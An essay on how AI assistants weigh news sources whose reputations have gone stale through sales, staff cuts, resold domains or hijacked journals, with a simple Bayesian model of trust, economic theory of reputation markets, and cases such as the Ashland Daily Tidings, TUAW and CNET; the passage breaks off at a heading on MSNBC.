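# How AI Assistants Should Judge Sources Whose Reputations Are Out of Date

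## How a source's reputation goes out of date

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions by searching the web and summarising the pages they find. Those pages sometimes disagree, and often only one covers the point, so the assistant has to judge how far to believe each. It bases that judgment partly on the page itself and partly on what its language model learned in training about the newspaper, journal or agency that published it.

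A model's training text ends at a fixed date, but sources keep changing afterward. Owners sell newspapers, reporters leave, and people with no connection to a closed newspaper buy its web address. A model may then rate this week's article as reliable because the newspaper was reliable ten years ago, when it had a full newsroom. It may also keep rating a newspaper as unreliable after new editors have fixed its problems.

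### Reliability, reputation and political leaning

A source is whoever is responsible for a piece of information, such as an outlet, a journal, an agency or a website. Its reliability is how often its factual claims are true on a given subject in a given period. The definition includes subject and period because a newspaper can report carefully on the local courts but carelessly on medicine, and because its record in 2015 is only limited evidence of its reliability in 2026. Reputation is what other people believe about that reliability. A reputation is stale when it comes from an earlier period and no longer matches the source's reliability, whether the source has improved or declined.

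Reputation also reflects things that have little to do with accuracy, especially fame. The non-expert annotators in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) marked about 95% of mainstream news outlets as trustworthy, probably because the names were popular. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that language models given two conflicting pieces of information also preferred the one from the more popular source.

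Reliability is harder to observe than fame, but Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) found in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that experts broadly agree on the relative quality of news sites. The researchers merged the experts' ratings into one list of 11,520 sites. Experts can share blind spots, however, and their ratings reflect how a site looked when they examined it.

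A source's political leaning is separate from its reliability. Ad Fontes Media's *Multi-Analyst Content Analysis Methodology* (2021) rates the two on different dimensions. In an interview with Poynter (2021) about media bias charts, Kelly McBride said that the quality of reporting and editing deserved attention as well as bias, and that it made no sense to rate local papers for bias because they serve communities with different politics. Models tend to confuse leaning with reliability. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, had six models label 2,286 news sites as reliable or unreliable, and compared the labels with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news sites against fixed criteria. Among the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable, the models labelled right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. A model that does this will misjudge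 the effect of a takeover, because a new owner can change a paper's politics without changing its accuracy, or the reverse.

### How sources change

| Change | What happens | Likely error of the old reputation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale followed by cost cutting | A new owner buys the title and spends less on reporting and checking | Too much trust |
| Loss of staff ("hollowing out") | The name stays, but the people and checks that made the source reliable go, with or without a sale | Too much trust |
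| New name, same newsroom | The staff and standards stay, and only the name goes | Too little trust, because the new name has no history |
| Resale of a web address ("revived domain") | Strangers buy the address of a closed publication and publish under its name | Too much trust, in people who never earned any |
| Political or owner control ("brand capture") | An owner, manager or government uses a trusted name for ends that its earlier standards would have ruled out | Too much trust, mainly on the subjects the new controller cares about |
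| Improvement after a bad period | New editors or owners bring in checks that the source used to lack | Too little trust |

Real publications have gone through these changes, sometimes several in a row. A sale alone is weak evidence that a publication has become less reliable, since some buyers spend more on reporting than the previous owner did.

Sources also change at different speeds. A web address can change hands in a day, while a newsroom can shrink for a decade without any one date on which the paper stopped being good. Without such a date, it is awkward to write a dated rating, which is a reliability rating that covers only what a source published within stated dates. Professional raters try to keep up with these changes. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists changes in content and ownership among the things its team tracks, along with "domain-hopping", where a publisher moves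 from one web address to another.

### How a model comes by its opinions

A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. For its Claude Sonnet 5.5 model, Anthropic (2026) describes that collection as a mix of public internet text, public and private datasets, and other material such as text that other models generated. Reporters cite Reuters as an authority, encyclopedias recount its history, and critics complain about the tabloids. As a model gets better at predicting such sentences, it comes to associate some names with accuracy and others with gossip, without needing a list of good newspapers. It is unclear exactly which sentences create these associations. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) includes a search of ten widely used training collections for source names that occur with the phrase "journalistic standards",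 but those counts were not enough to explain which sources the models favoured.

The result is a credibility prior, which is the trust a model gives a source because of its name, before weighing what the source says. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, measured this trust by giving nine models only the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asking for a credibility score from 0 to 1. GPT-4o gave Reuters 1.0, citing in part its "long history of providing reliable news". A score based on a long history will barely change when the source's current reliability does.

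Across the sites that all nine models rated, the models' rankings correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, but with the human experts' ranking at only 0.50. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relation. The models came from three different companies, so they most likely agreed because they were trained on much of the same text.

Showing a model a site's current homepage does not change its ratings much. When Loru and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash only a site's address, it scored 0.78 against NewsGuard's labels on a measure where 1 is perfect; with the text of the homepage, it scored 0.86. For GPT-4o mini, the two figures were 0.77 and 0.79. These models are old, but newer work finds the same kind of recall. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) changed only the masthead on pictures of news articles, and the judged credibility followed the name,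 in an order close to that of professional raters. They call the prior mostly warranted, with local errors such as too high a score for the Daily Mail. That seems right, since a model without such a prior would have to treat Reuters and the National Enquirer alike, but the prior does not indicate what period it reflects.

### The training cutoff

The training cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains little or nothing. The text thins out before it stops. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* uses the term "reliable knowledge cutoff" for the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable", and gives February 2025 for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of that model's training data. The training data therefore includes some text from the five months between those dates,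 but not much.

The newest models' training data ends only months before the present. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for the whole current line-up, including Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists April 30, 2026. As of December 2026, a newspaper's change of ownership would be wholly missing from these models' training data only if it happened in roughly the last half year.

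AI assistants' opinions of newspapers may be more than half a year old. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events with known dates, to find where their answers suddenly got worse. Several models had more than one such drop. Claude Sonnet 4, with a declared cutoff of January 2025, averaged 1.25 out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Some of the first drop came from more frequent refusals, but the pattern fits a model trained on broad text up to early 2023 and a thinner selection afterwards.

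Old text also reappears in newer web data. *Dated Data* (2024) traced part of the mismatch between models' advertised and actual cutoffs to Common Crawl, a public web archive whose releases contain text older than their dates suggest. The paper gives the example of a person who takes tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that the model's version of the tax code stops at 2022.

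The lag is probably longer for a newspaper's reputation than for a tax code, where a new edition replaces the old one. A newspaper sold in early 2026 has decades of respectful citations and perhaps a few dozen articles about the sale. Training on next-word prediction doesn't teach the model that those few dozen articles should outweigh the rest.

Telling the model today's date may not fix this. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models a new "current year" in their instructions. When asked the year, the models gave the new one in 94.6% of cases. But the year implied by their grammar, such as whether they continued "In 2027 there" with "was" or "will", changed in 1.7%. The experiment tested verb tenses, not trust in newspapers, but it shows that a model can give the right date while still behaving as if it were the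 year its training text ended.

### Where the old reputation enters an answer

Most assistants now make up for the cutoff with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches documents and gives them to the model to answer from. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the model decides whether the question needs a search, the system runs the search and returns results, and the model may search again before writing an answer with citations. ChatGPT works similarly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Search*, it rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries, reviews the first results and may then send narrower queries.

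In an invented case, a user asks in December 2026 whether a pressure cooker they bought in June is under recall. The top result is an article from that week in the Harwick Courier, a regional paper with a good record over ninety years. A holding company bought the Courier last year, dismissed most of its reporters and now fills it with hastily rewritten press releases. According to the article, the recall covers only cookers sold before March. The safety regulator's own notice, further down the results, covers every cooker of that model.

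The assistant does search, because recalls can change. Anthropic's guidance has Claude search for recent news and for products that might have changed, and answer directly from "stable knowledge" such as established facts. But the user is also implicitly asking whether the Courier is still a good newspaper. A model that has read ninety years of praise for the Courier is likely to treat its quality as an established fact and not check.

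Each result that Anthropic's search tool returns includes an address, a title, the date of the site's last update and the page's content, but not who owns the site or since when. An old reputation may already have helped the Courier reach the top of the results, because OpenAI says its ranking uses factors that help users find reliable information, though it doesn't name those factors.

The credibility prior does the most harm in the next step, when the model compares the pages. It can lead the model to accept the Courier's claim over the regulator's notice. It can also end the search early, because one clear article from a respected paper looks sufficient, so the model never opens the notice and sees no conflict. The model should look for corroboration, meaning support from sources that did not copy the claim from one another, so five websites that repeat the Courier's article would not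 count.

The user now reads a confident answer that cites a familiar name. OpenAI advises people to open the cited source, check when it was published or updated, and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. The advice is sound, but checking the date won't reveal the problem here, because the article is from this week and it is the source's reputation that is out of date.

### Two errors, and who pays for them

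A model is well calibrated when its confidence in claims matches how often they are true. For example, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence should be true. Suppose 95% of the Courier's factual statements were true before the sale and 75% are true now. A model that gives them 95% confidence was well calibrated on the Courier before the sale but is now overconfident by 20 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

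An ordinary calibration test would barely detect this error. If one in twenty of the sources that the model trusts at 95% has declined to 75% accuracy, as the Courier has, and all of them supply equally many claims, then 94% of the claims at that level are still true (0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 75 = 94). The model looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, even though it overestimates the Courier's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Finding outdated reputations requires testing the model on sources that have changed.

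Trusting a source that has declined harms the user first, who in this case keeps cooking with a dangerous pot. It also harms people the paper falsely accuses, and rival papers that still pay reporters but lose readers to the declining paper because of its old reputation. It rewards the buyer too, because the longer the old trust lasts, the more a good name is worth to someone who plans to let the paper's quality drop.

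The opposite error is to distrust a source that has not declined, or that has recovered. The user then misses a true warning, and the newsroom loses readers who would have paid for its work. A town with a single paper may have no other source of local news. A newsroom that changes only its name is especially vulnerable, because its reputation is attached to the old name. Yang and Menczer found that larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, which is honest design but leaves a renamed paper without the trust it had earned. A model can also attach the wrong history to an address: five of their nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. False accusations do similar harm, since text from a campaign against an accurate paper can end up in training data.

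Some models distrust many reliable sources. In Loru and colleagues' comparison of six models, Llama 4 Maverick labelled 35% of the sites that NewsGuard rated reliable as unreliable, and GPT-4o mini labelled 32%, whereas all six recognised at least 85% of the unreliable sites. These figures do not separate outdated opinions from other causes, and the researchers suspect that a homepage reveals too little about corrections and ownership. Still, the figures are a reason to be wary of cutting a source's score whenever it changes owners. In models that already reject about a third of reliable sites, doing so would reduce undeserved trust but increase undeserved distrust.

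How much harm an error does depends on what the source is claiming. A false alarm about a pressure cooker leads to a needless phone call to the manufacturer, while a false reassurance can lead to a burn. The assistant should therefore require strong support before repeating the Courier's statement that a June cooker is safe, and much less before passing on a warning from the same paper.

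## Theory: how much trust should survive time and a change of owner

How much support an assistant should demand for a claim in the Harwick Courier depends on how likely the paper is to be as good as it was. A good record is evidence of that only if something lasting produced it, such as careful editors or a habit of phoning people to check. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) make a similar point about firms in *Reputations in Repeated Games*. In the standard theory, if customers already know everything about a firm's costs and motives, even a long run of good service gives them no reason to expect that service to continue. The record becomes informative once customers are unsure what kind of firm it is. A simple model of newspapers therefore needs at least two kinds of paper and a way for one kind to turn into the other.

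### A paper that is either sound or degraded

Suppose that a sound newspaper gets 95% of its factual claims right and a degraded one gets 70% right. The assistant can't see which kind a paper is, so it assigns a probability that the paper is sound, which this section calls "trust". Trust is 0.95 at the training cutoff, and every year a sound paper has a 5% chance of becoming degraded. For now, degraded papers stay degraded. All of these numbers are assumptions.

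If the assistant hears nothing about the paper, trust falls by a twentieth each year:

- after one year, 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.903
- after two years, 0.903 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

A new claim could come from a sound paper or a degraded one, so the confidence it deserves is the average of the two accuracy rates, weighted by the probability of each case: 0.857 × 0.95 + 0.143 × 0.70 ≈ 0.91. At the cutoff, the same calculation gives 0.94. Two years without new information therefore lower confidence by less than three percentage points, and an assistant that discarded every reputation older than its cutoff would usually make a bigger mistake than one that left them all unchanged.

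Checking the paper's claims has a much larger effect. Say the assistant compares ten recent claims with court records and official notices, and three are wrong. An error is six times as likely from a degraded paper as from a sound one (0.30 / 0.05), and a correct claim is 0.74 times as likely (0.70 / 0.95). Together, the three errors and seven correct claims give 6³ × (0.70 / 0.95)⁷ ≈ 25, so the checks favour "degraded" by about 25 to 1. The odds that the paper was sound were 6 to 1 before the checks and are 6 to 25 afterwards, which is a trust of 0.19. The assistant's confidence in the paper's next claim should then be about 0.75.

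A single error changes the result considerably. With two wrong claims in ten, trust would have ended at 0.66. With one, it would have risen to 0.94, because sound papers also make occasional mistakes. About six correct claims offset one error.

### Recovery, and news of a sale

The model can also give degraded papers a 2% chance of recovering each year. This makes almost no difference over two years to a paper that starts with a good reputation, and trust in it is still 0.86. It matters more for a paper with a bad reputation. If trust in a paper was 0.05 at the cutoff, ten years later it is 0.17 with recovery in the model and 0.03 without it. If ten out of ten checked claims then turn out to be right, trust rises to 0.81 with recovery but only to 0.40 without it. An assistant that leaves out recovery will therefore attribute many of a reformed paper's correct claims to luck.

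The two yearly rates also imply that 29% of such newspapers are sound in the long run, because without new evidence trust drifts towards 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 0.29 wherever it started. Someone who thinks the true share is 70% would have to raise the recovery rate to about 12% or lower the rate of decline. This is a useful check on the rates, since the share of papers that are sound at one time is easier to estimate than how often they change.

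Learning whether a paper was sold in a given year changes the estimated chance that it declined that year. Suppose that one paper in ten changes hands in a given year, and that a paper has a 20% chance of declining in the year of its sale. If the average over all papers is 5%, the chance for papers that stay with their owner is about 3.3%. An assistant that has looked for a sale and found none can therefore trust the paper a little more than an assistant that hasn't looked. The table again leaves out recovery.

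| What the assistant knows two years after the cutoff | Trust | Confidence in a new claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| The paper has kept its owner | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| The paper changed hands in the second year | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Three of ten checked claims were wrong | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Even if a sale makes decline six times as likely, confidence in a claim falls by only three or four percentage points. The 20% is a placeholder for an estimate from statistical studies of takeovers, and it should differ from buyer to buyer.

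### Reputation as an asset that can be sold

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name. Customers judge a firm by its name and can't see when the name has changed hands. In this model, firms always trade names, and there is no equilibrium (no stable pattern of behaviour) in which only good firms buy the good ones. The intuition is that if only good firms bought good names, customers would treat a good name as proof of quality and pay the top price, so bad firms would want to buy one too.

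Mailath and Samuelson (2000), in *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, look more closely at which firms buy which reputations. In their model, competent firms can choose to make an effort and inept firms can't, but customers see only noisy signs of the difference. Now and then a firm leaves, and newcomers of both kinds compete to buy its reputation. A competent newcomer is most likely to buy an average reputation and build it up. Inept newcomers do better by buying a low reputation, or by buying a high one and running it down.

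The two-state model helps show why. One error lowers trust from 0.99 to only 0.94, but from 0.50 to 0.14. An excellent name therefore protects a careless owner through several mistakes, while an average name gives hardly any protection. A careful owner has more to gain with an average name, because one correct claim raises trust from 0.50 to 0.58 but can hardly raise it above 0.99.

If this holds for newspapers, an assistant should worry more about the sale of a highly regarded paper than that of an average one. That seems right only as a tendency, because someone who buys a newspaper also gets its subscribers, archives and staff, and may want influence or civic standing more than the profit from letting its quality decline.

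The customers in these models are also less naive than an assistant whose trust in sources was fixed at its training cutoff. They know that bad firms sometimes buy good names and, unlike the assistant, they discount every name accordingly, so they are not fooled on average.

Economic models give mixed support for making every sale of a name visible. In Tadelis (2001), *The Market for Reputations as an Incentive Mechanism*, owners near retirement still have a reason to work hard because they can sell the name, and society can be worse off when customers know about the sale. Filipovich (2000) shows for several model economies that trade in names doesn't improve what customers get and can make it worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, find that good firms are more likely to be able to sell their trademarks when they retire, but that the trade can reduce what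 a reputation earns them while they are still working.

An assistant should discount a newspaper's reputation after a sale by about as much as the evidence supports. If assistants steeply discounted every newspaper that was sold, a conscientious owner would get less for the paper and have less reason to maintain its quality until the sale. Buyers who meant to maintain that quality would also be paying for a name that lost its value on the day they bought it.

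Another argument for letting trust fade concerns incentives. Wolitzky (2024) explains it in the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, using Mailath and Samuelson's model, in which a firm's type has a fixed chance of being redrawn each period. If effort costs little enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always work hard, but it disappears if the chance of a redraw is zero. Without redraws, a long enough run of success would make customers so sure of the firm that one bad result would barely affect their trust. The firm could then stop trying, and customers can work that out in advance. The chance of a redraw keeps customers slightly unsure, which preserves the firm's incentive to work hard. Even then, high effort isn't guaranteed, because there is another equilibrium in which customers expect no effort and firms make none.

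A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on what customers learn from. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009), *Reputation for Quality*, quality depends on the firm's past investments, and reputation is the market's belief about that quality. Wolitzky describes two extreme cases. If customers learn only from breakdowns, such as scandals, a firm that has had one stops investing for good. If they learn only from breakthroughs, a firm with a high reputation stops investing until its reputation has fallen far enough to make investment worthwhile again. An assistant that records exposed errors but never counts claims that proved correct is close to the first case, and a disgraced newspaper would then have little to gain from improving.

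### Estimating truth and reliability together

So far the assistant has had court records to check claims against, but often it has only sources that disagree. Truth discovery methods simultaneously estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable. They give more weight to sources that are usually right, and treat claims from those sources as more likely to be true.

Suppose three websites forecast a high of 20, 21 and 29 degrees. The average is 23.3, and the third site gets the least weight because it is furthest from that average. If each site's weight is one divided by its squared distance from the average, the new weighted average is 21.5. The method can then recalculate the distances and weights, and in practice it does this over many forecasts at once. It doesn't need the actual temperature, but if two of the three sites were wrong in the same way, it would give the least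 weight to the accurate one.

Early versions worked on a single snapshot of the data. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) extended the idea to facts that change. The researchers collected Manhattan restaurant listings from 12 websites every week for about two months. In that time 467 restaurants vanished from at least one site or appeared there as closed. The researchers phoned all of them and found that 280 had really shut. Treating every deletion as a closure would have been right 60% of the time. Waiting until two sites had deleted a restaurant was right 94% of the time but caught only 34% of the closures. The full method was right 86% of the time and caught 87% of the closures.

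It did this partly by scoring sites on several qualities. Exactness is high when few of a site's updates are wrong, freshness measures how quickly the site picks up changes, and coverage measures how many it picks up at all. The New York Times listings had an exactness of 0.98 but a freshness of 0.38, and they still included 75 closed restaurants. A single accuracy score would have made slow updates look like wrong ones.

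However, Dong and colleagues give each site one set of scores for the whole period. Their model lets the restaurants and the sites' copying habits change, but not the sites' quality. That hardly matters over eight weeks, but it would over a takeover. Suppose a newspaper with 1,000 checked claims and a 5% error rate makes 15 errors in its first 50 claims under a new owner. Its lifetime error rate rises only to 6.2%, but in the two-state model, those 50 results are more than ten million times as likely if the newspaper is "degraded" than if it isn't.

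One remedy is to give evidence less weight as it ages. Li, Li and colleagues (2015), in *On the Discovery of Evolving Truth*, multiply the weight of past claims and errors by a decay factor between 0 and 1 at every time step. With a factor of 0.9, an error from ten steps ago counts about a third as much as one from today. In tests on weather forecasts, stock data and flight times, decay on its own reduced the average error by only 0.2% for weather and about 2% for the other two. The best factor varied with the data, from close to 0 for stocks to close to 1 for weather, with flights in between.

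These modest gains don't tell us much about newspapers, because the reliability of Li and colleagues' sources fluctuated around a steady level, with no apparent change of owner. Decay also handles sudden changes poorly, since it discounts older evidence at the same rate whether or not anything has happened. An assistant that knows when a newspaper was sold can instead discount its record from before the sale.

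*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) comes closer to what an assistant needs. Its sources are people who label data and whose accuracy rises and falls. The method keeps a set of weighted guesses about each person's current accuracy, updates the weights as new labels arrive, and uses the result to decide whom to ask next. It tracked the annotators' accuracy quite well without an answer key, and beat the simpler method of asking everyone and taking a majority vote. A news assistant has a harder job because it can't ask every newspaper the same question and has to rely on what they chose to publish.

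A newspaper can also look less trustworthy just because it has started covering a more contested subject. Tabibian, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Distilling Information Reliability and Source Trustworthiness from Digital Traces*, try to separate the effect of the subject from that of the source, using about 10.4 million additions of source links to Wikipedia articles and about 9 million removals. In their model, the rate at which editors remove a link at any moment is the sum of two parts, one for how unsettled the article is at that time and one for how little the source deserves trust on that topic. The model attributed quick removals mostly to the source and later ones mostly to the article. Counting only the source's part, a link to Twitter in a music article had a 56% chance of removal within six months, compared with 15% for a link to the Guardian.

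Link removal is a poor measure of error because editors may delete a link after hearing that the source is bad. An outdated reputation then ends up in the data meant to correct it. Tabibian and colleagues also hold each source's trustworthiness constant over time and leave changes in trustworthiness to future work. The natural next step seems to be to combine their separation of topic from source with trustworthiness that can change.

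### Copied claims and scarce checks

All of these methods go wrong when sources copy one another. Suppose three outlets, each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, report the same thing. If they worked independently, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the odds are only 4 to 1. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives examples of false stories that spread across many sources, including a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a second bankruptcy of United Airlines.

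Shared mistakes are the best clue to copying, because two sources can learn a true fact independently. Dong and colleagues assume by default that a question has 100 possible wrong answers and that a copier repeats 80% of what the original publishes. An independent source that errs 5% of the time would give a particular wrong answer with probability 0.0005, so a shared mistake is about 1,600 times as likely from a copier. Shared mistakes are often weaker evidence in news, where there may be few possible wrong answers. If the only wrong answer is that a living man is dead, the ratio drops to about 16. Detecting copying also takes computing time, and Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that allowing for it could slow truth finding by a factor of ten to a hundred with the methods available at the time.

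Copying also distorts the verdict on a single paper. If all three errors among the ten checked claims came from one faulty press release, they are closer to one failure of checking than to three. Counting them as one error alongside the seven correct claims gives a trust of 0.89 instead of the earlier 0.19. So an assistant should find out whether the errors share an origin before it marks a source down.

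There are often too few checks to reach a verdict. Lowering trust from 0.86 to 0.05 takes about 15 independent checks on average if a paper's accuracy has fallen to 70%, and about 230 if it has fallen only to 90%. Few local papers publish that many claims that an outsider can verify in a reasonable time, and splitting the record by subject, as a captured paper requires, leaves even fewer in each part. Checked claims are also a skewed sample because fact-checkers pick the ones that look doubtful, so a paper that gets three in ten of them wrong might still be fairly reliable overall.

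Facts about staffing and ownership therefore matter most when a decline is slight or recent. They are weaker evidence than a good set of checks, but the assistant can learn them on the day of the change.

### When the name, the staff and the address part ways

The two-state model assumes that this year's Courier is the same source as last year's. Suppose the reporters whom the new owner dismissed start a newsletter, the Harwick Record. The owner keeps the Courier's name but moves the paper to a new web address, and a stranger buys the old address. Three publications now have some link to the Courier's ninety good years.

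The economic models attribute reliability to different things. In Mailath and Samuelson's market for names, competence belongs to the firm that currently holds the name, so a new holder may be more or less competent from the first day. This fits the resale of a web address, where everything changes at once. In Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model, quality depends on past investment and persists for a while after that investment stops. This fits a newspaper whose new owner stops hiring, because its experienced reporters continue to produce good work until they leave. After such a purchase, trust should decline over the following years rather than drop on the day of the sale.

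Asking which publication is the real Courier is probably the wrong way to divide up the trust. Only one of them can own the name, but more than one can be accurate. It is more useful to ask how much of what made the old paper reliable each successor still has. A rough rule is to set a successor's trust to

k × (trust in the old paper) + (1 − k) × (trust in an unknown paper of the same kind),

where k is the probability that the old paper's people and checks carried over. Say the old paper's trust was 0.86 and an unknown local site deserves 0.40. A newsroom that changed only its name might have a k of 0.9, which gives 0.81. The stranger at the old address has a k of 0 and gets 0.40, or less if buying a dead newspaper's address is itself a bad sign. If the Record has most of the reporters but no editor or lawyer, a k of 0.5 gives it 0.63.

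These values of k are guesses. A real assistant would have to estimate k from mastheads, bylines, ownership records and announcements. It would also have to guard against impostors, because anyone can claim to be the old staff of a respected paper. Bylines in the Courier's archive from before the sale are better evidence than the Record's "About us" page, provided the reporters themselves confirm that they have moved.

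## Cases of trusted names that changed

The fictional Harwick case resembles a real one in Ashland, a city in southern Oregon. Rosebud Media, the last owner of the Ashland Daily Tidings, closed the newspaper in January 2023, 147 years after it was founded in 1876, and its web address went dead. Almost at once, a site with the old name and eight listed contributors appeared at that address. Haas (2024), in *AI slop is already invading Oregon’s local journalism*, looked for all eight and found that none was a reporter working in southern Oregon. The site's operators had stolen several of the names and photographs. The outdoors stories carried the byline of Joe Minihane, who, according to the site, covered more than 1,200 miles of the state for ten stories in his first month. Minihane is a British writer who has been to Oregon once, on holiday in Portland.

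Many of the articles were copied from other people's reporting. Bert Etling, a former editor of the Tidings, now runs a rival site called Ashland.news. His reporters kept finding their own stories on the revived site, with new headlines and slightly altered sentences but the same facts and quotes. A copied story can be as accurate as the original, so checking a few claims might not reveal the copying. An assistant that found the story on both sites would also count one report as two.

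Etling noticed the fake soon after it appeared, but the wider public didn't learn of it until December 2024, nearly two years after the real paper closed. Readers could have checked the site's ownership all along, because it named its owner as Difference Media, a Texas company founded to promote Christian music. The company told Haas that it owned no newspapers. The site stayed online after it was exposed. Google removed its advertising from some pages, but the front page still carried ads that December. Rosebud's former owner decided not to sue the operators, whom his lawyers believed to be abroad.

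A model trained before 2023 would have learned that the Tidings was a real local paper with a long history, and would therefore trust the impostor. A later model trained on coverage of the fraud, such as WBUR's *How AI slop invaded local journalism in Oregon* (2025), might make a different mistake and treat everything the Tidings ever printed as fake.

Other buyers don't imitate a newsroom. The Southwest Journal, a neighbourhood paper in Minneapolis, closed at the end of 2020 after 31 years, and its publishers stopped paying for the web address. By February 2023 the site carried articles on handling raw chicken and on bitcoin casino games. The new owner, a businessman in Belgrade, told Twin Cities Business that his company had more than 1,300 websites and would never write news (*Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave*, 2023). A program that checked only the address could not detect that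 this was no longer a Minneapolis paper, though any reader could see it.

The same company's contact details appeared on the old site of the Washington News-Reporter, in Washington, Georgia. The paper had merged with two neighbouring papers and moved to a new web address, while its old site filled up with posts about matcha tea and engagement rings. An assistant that attaches a reputation to a web address would wrongly trust those posts and fail to recognise the surviving newsroom's reputation.

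A web address can carry someone else's text for a while even if its owner is still operating. Laptop Mag found AI-generated junk on web pages of the chip maker Nvidia and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The two organisations later took the pages down or restored them.

### The rewritten archive

When new owners revive a closed publication's domain, an AI assistant could use a dated rating and trust only what the publication put out before it closed. This fails if the new owners tamper with the old articles.

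The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, was a popular blog about Apple that shut down in 2015. It later passed to a private equity firm and then to a company in Hong Kong. In July 2024 new articles began to appear there under the name of Christina Warren, a technology journalist who had left more than a decade earlier. 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* describes how the new owners had also run the blog's old articles through a summarising tool and published the results as the archive. They put former writers' names on pieces those people hadn't written, and replaced the photographs of dozens of staff with AI-generated faces.

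A page on the revived site dated 2010 may therefore be a 2024 machine paraphrase. It has a real subject, a plausible date and the name of someone who did work there, so a favorable rating for "TUAW until 2015" would cover it. Since the date on the page is no help, an assistant has to rely on when someone outside the company saved a copy. A copy that a library or web archive made before the sale is far better evidence than the live page. The Southwest Journal's new owner likewise kept a few old articles under made-up bylines, some with wrong dates that he corrected when the magazine's reporter pointed them out. The Hennepin County Library has the paper's original files.

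A more recent training cutoff could make a model worse at handling TUAW's archive, because training data collected after the sale may include both versions of an article, and nothing in the text shows which came first. Data collected before the sale includes only the originals.

A revived website can mislead people even if its name isn't a trusted one. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, closed in 2018 after a scandal over its use of Facebook data. In the summer of 2023, Tactical Tech, a Berlin organisation that studies the political use of personal data, noticed that the company's old website was back online at the same address, with additions and edits. Researchers use the site as evidence of what the company said about itself, so anyone who quoted the revived version might be attributing a stranger's words to the company.

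Academic journals are also targets of this fraud. Hijackers copy a journal's title and registration number onto a lookalike site, or take over its lapsed web address, and charge authors to publish there with little or no peer review. Retraction Watch, which reports on withdrawn and fraudulent research, lists more than 300 hijacked journals, including Sylwan, a Polish forestry journal founded in 1820. Two centuries of citations to the real Sylwan may lead a model to trust a paper from the copy, even though the copy's address differs from the one on the real publisher's site.

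### CNET, and errors in one corner of a site

CNET has reviewed technology since the 1990s. Red Ventures, a marketing company, bought it from ViacomCBS in 2020 (Axios, *Red Ventures sells CNET to Ziff Davis*, 2024), but CNET kept its newsroom and its address. In November 2022, it began publishing personal finance articles under the byline "CNET Money Staff". An AI system had written them, with many errors and some passages copied from other writers, according to Thubron's *CNET's AI-generated news experiment leads to Wikipedia downgrading its reliability rating*. One article said that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, instead of $300.

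The technology site Futurism exposed the practice in January 2023, about two months after it started. CNET paused it and later corrected 41 of the 77 articles. CNET said those 77 were about 1% of what it published in the period. They would have raised an error rate for the whole site by only about half a percentage point, but someone reading one of them had roughly an even chance of getting an article that needed correcting. The visible warning was the byline, which a rating for the whole site would not have reflected.

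The episode was serious even though it involved only 1% of the output, because human editors were supposed to check those articles and let through a mistake that anyone with a savings account could spot. The decline may also have begun earlier. Wikipedia's editors date a loss of standards from October 2020, soon after the purchase. In 2023 The Verge reported pressure to please advertisers, a claim CNET called false and unfair to its staff. This slower change, if it happened, has no clear date, unlike the AI articles.

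Ziff Davis bought CNET in August 2024 for a little over $100 million. That was $400 million less than Red Ventures had paid, according to The Desk's *Red Ventures takes a loss on CNET, sells it to Ziff-Davis* (2024). CNET's damaged reputation may explain part of the drop, but the market for advertising-funded websites had also changed in the four years between the two sales.

CNET still belonged to Ziff Davis in May 2026, when *Dwell, Domino And Business Of Home Acquired By Ziff Davis* (Chowdhry, 2026) listed it among the company's main titles. Its sister site ZDNET, which was part of the same sale, has since hired one of its former managing editors as editor in chief (Roush, 2026, *ZDNET hires Picaro as editor in chief*). These are reasons to reassess CNET, but they don't prove that it has recovered. A model whose training text about CNET mostly predates 2020 would have trusted the savings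 article, while one trained on a lot of text about the 2023 scandal could just as easily dismiss a careful phone review from 2026.

### MSNBC's new name

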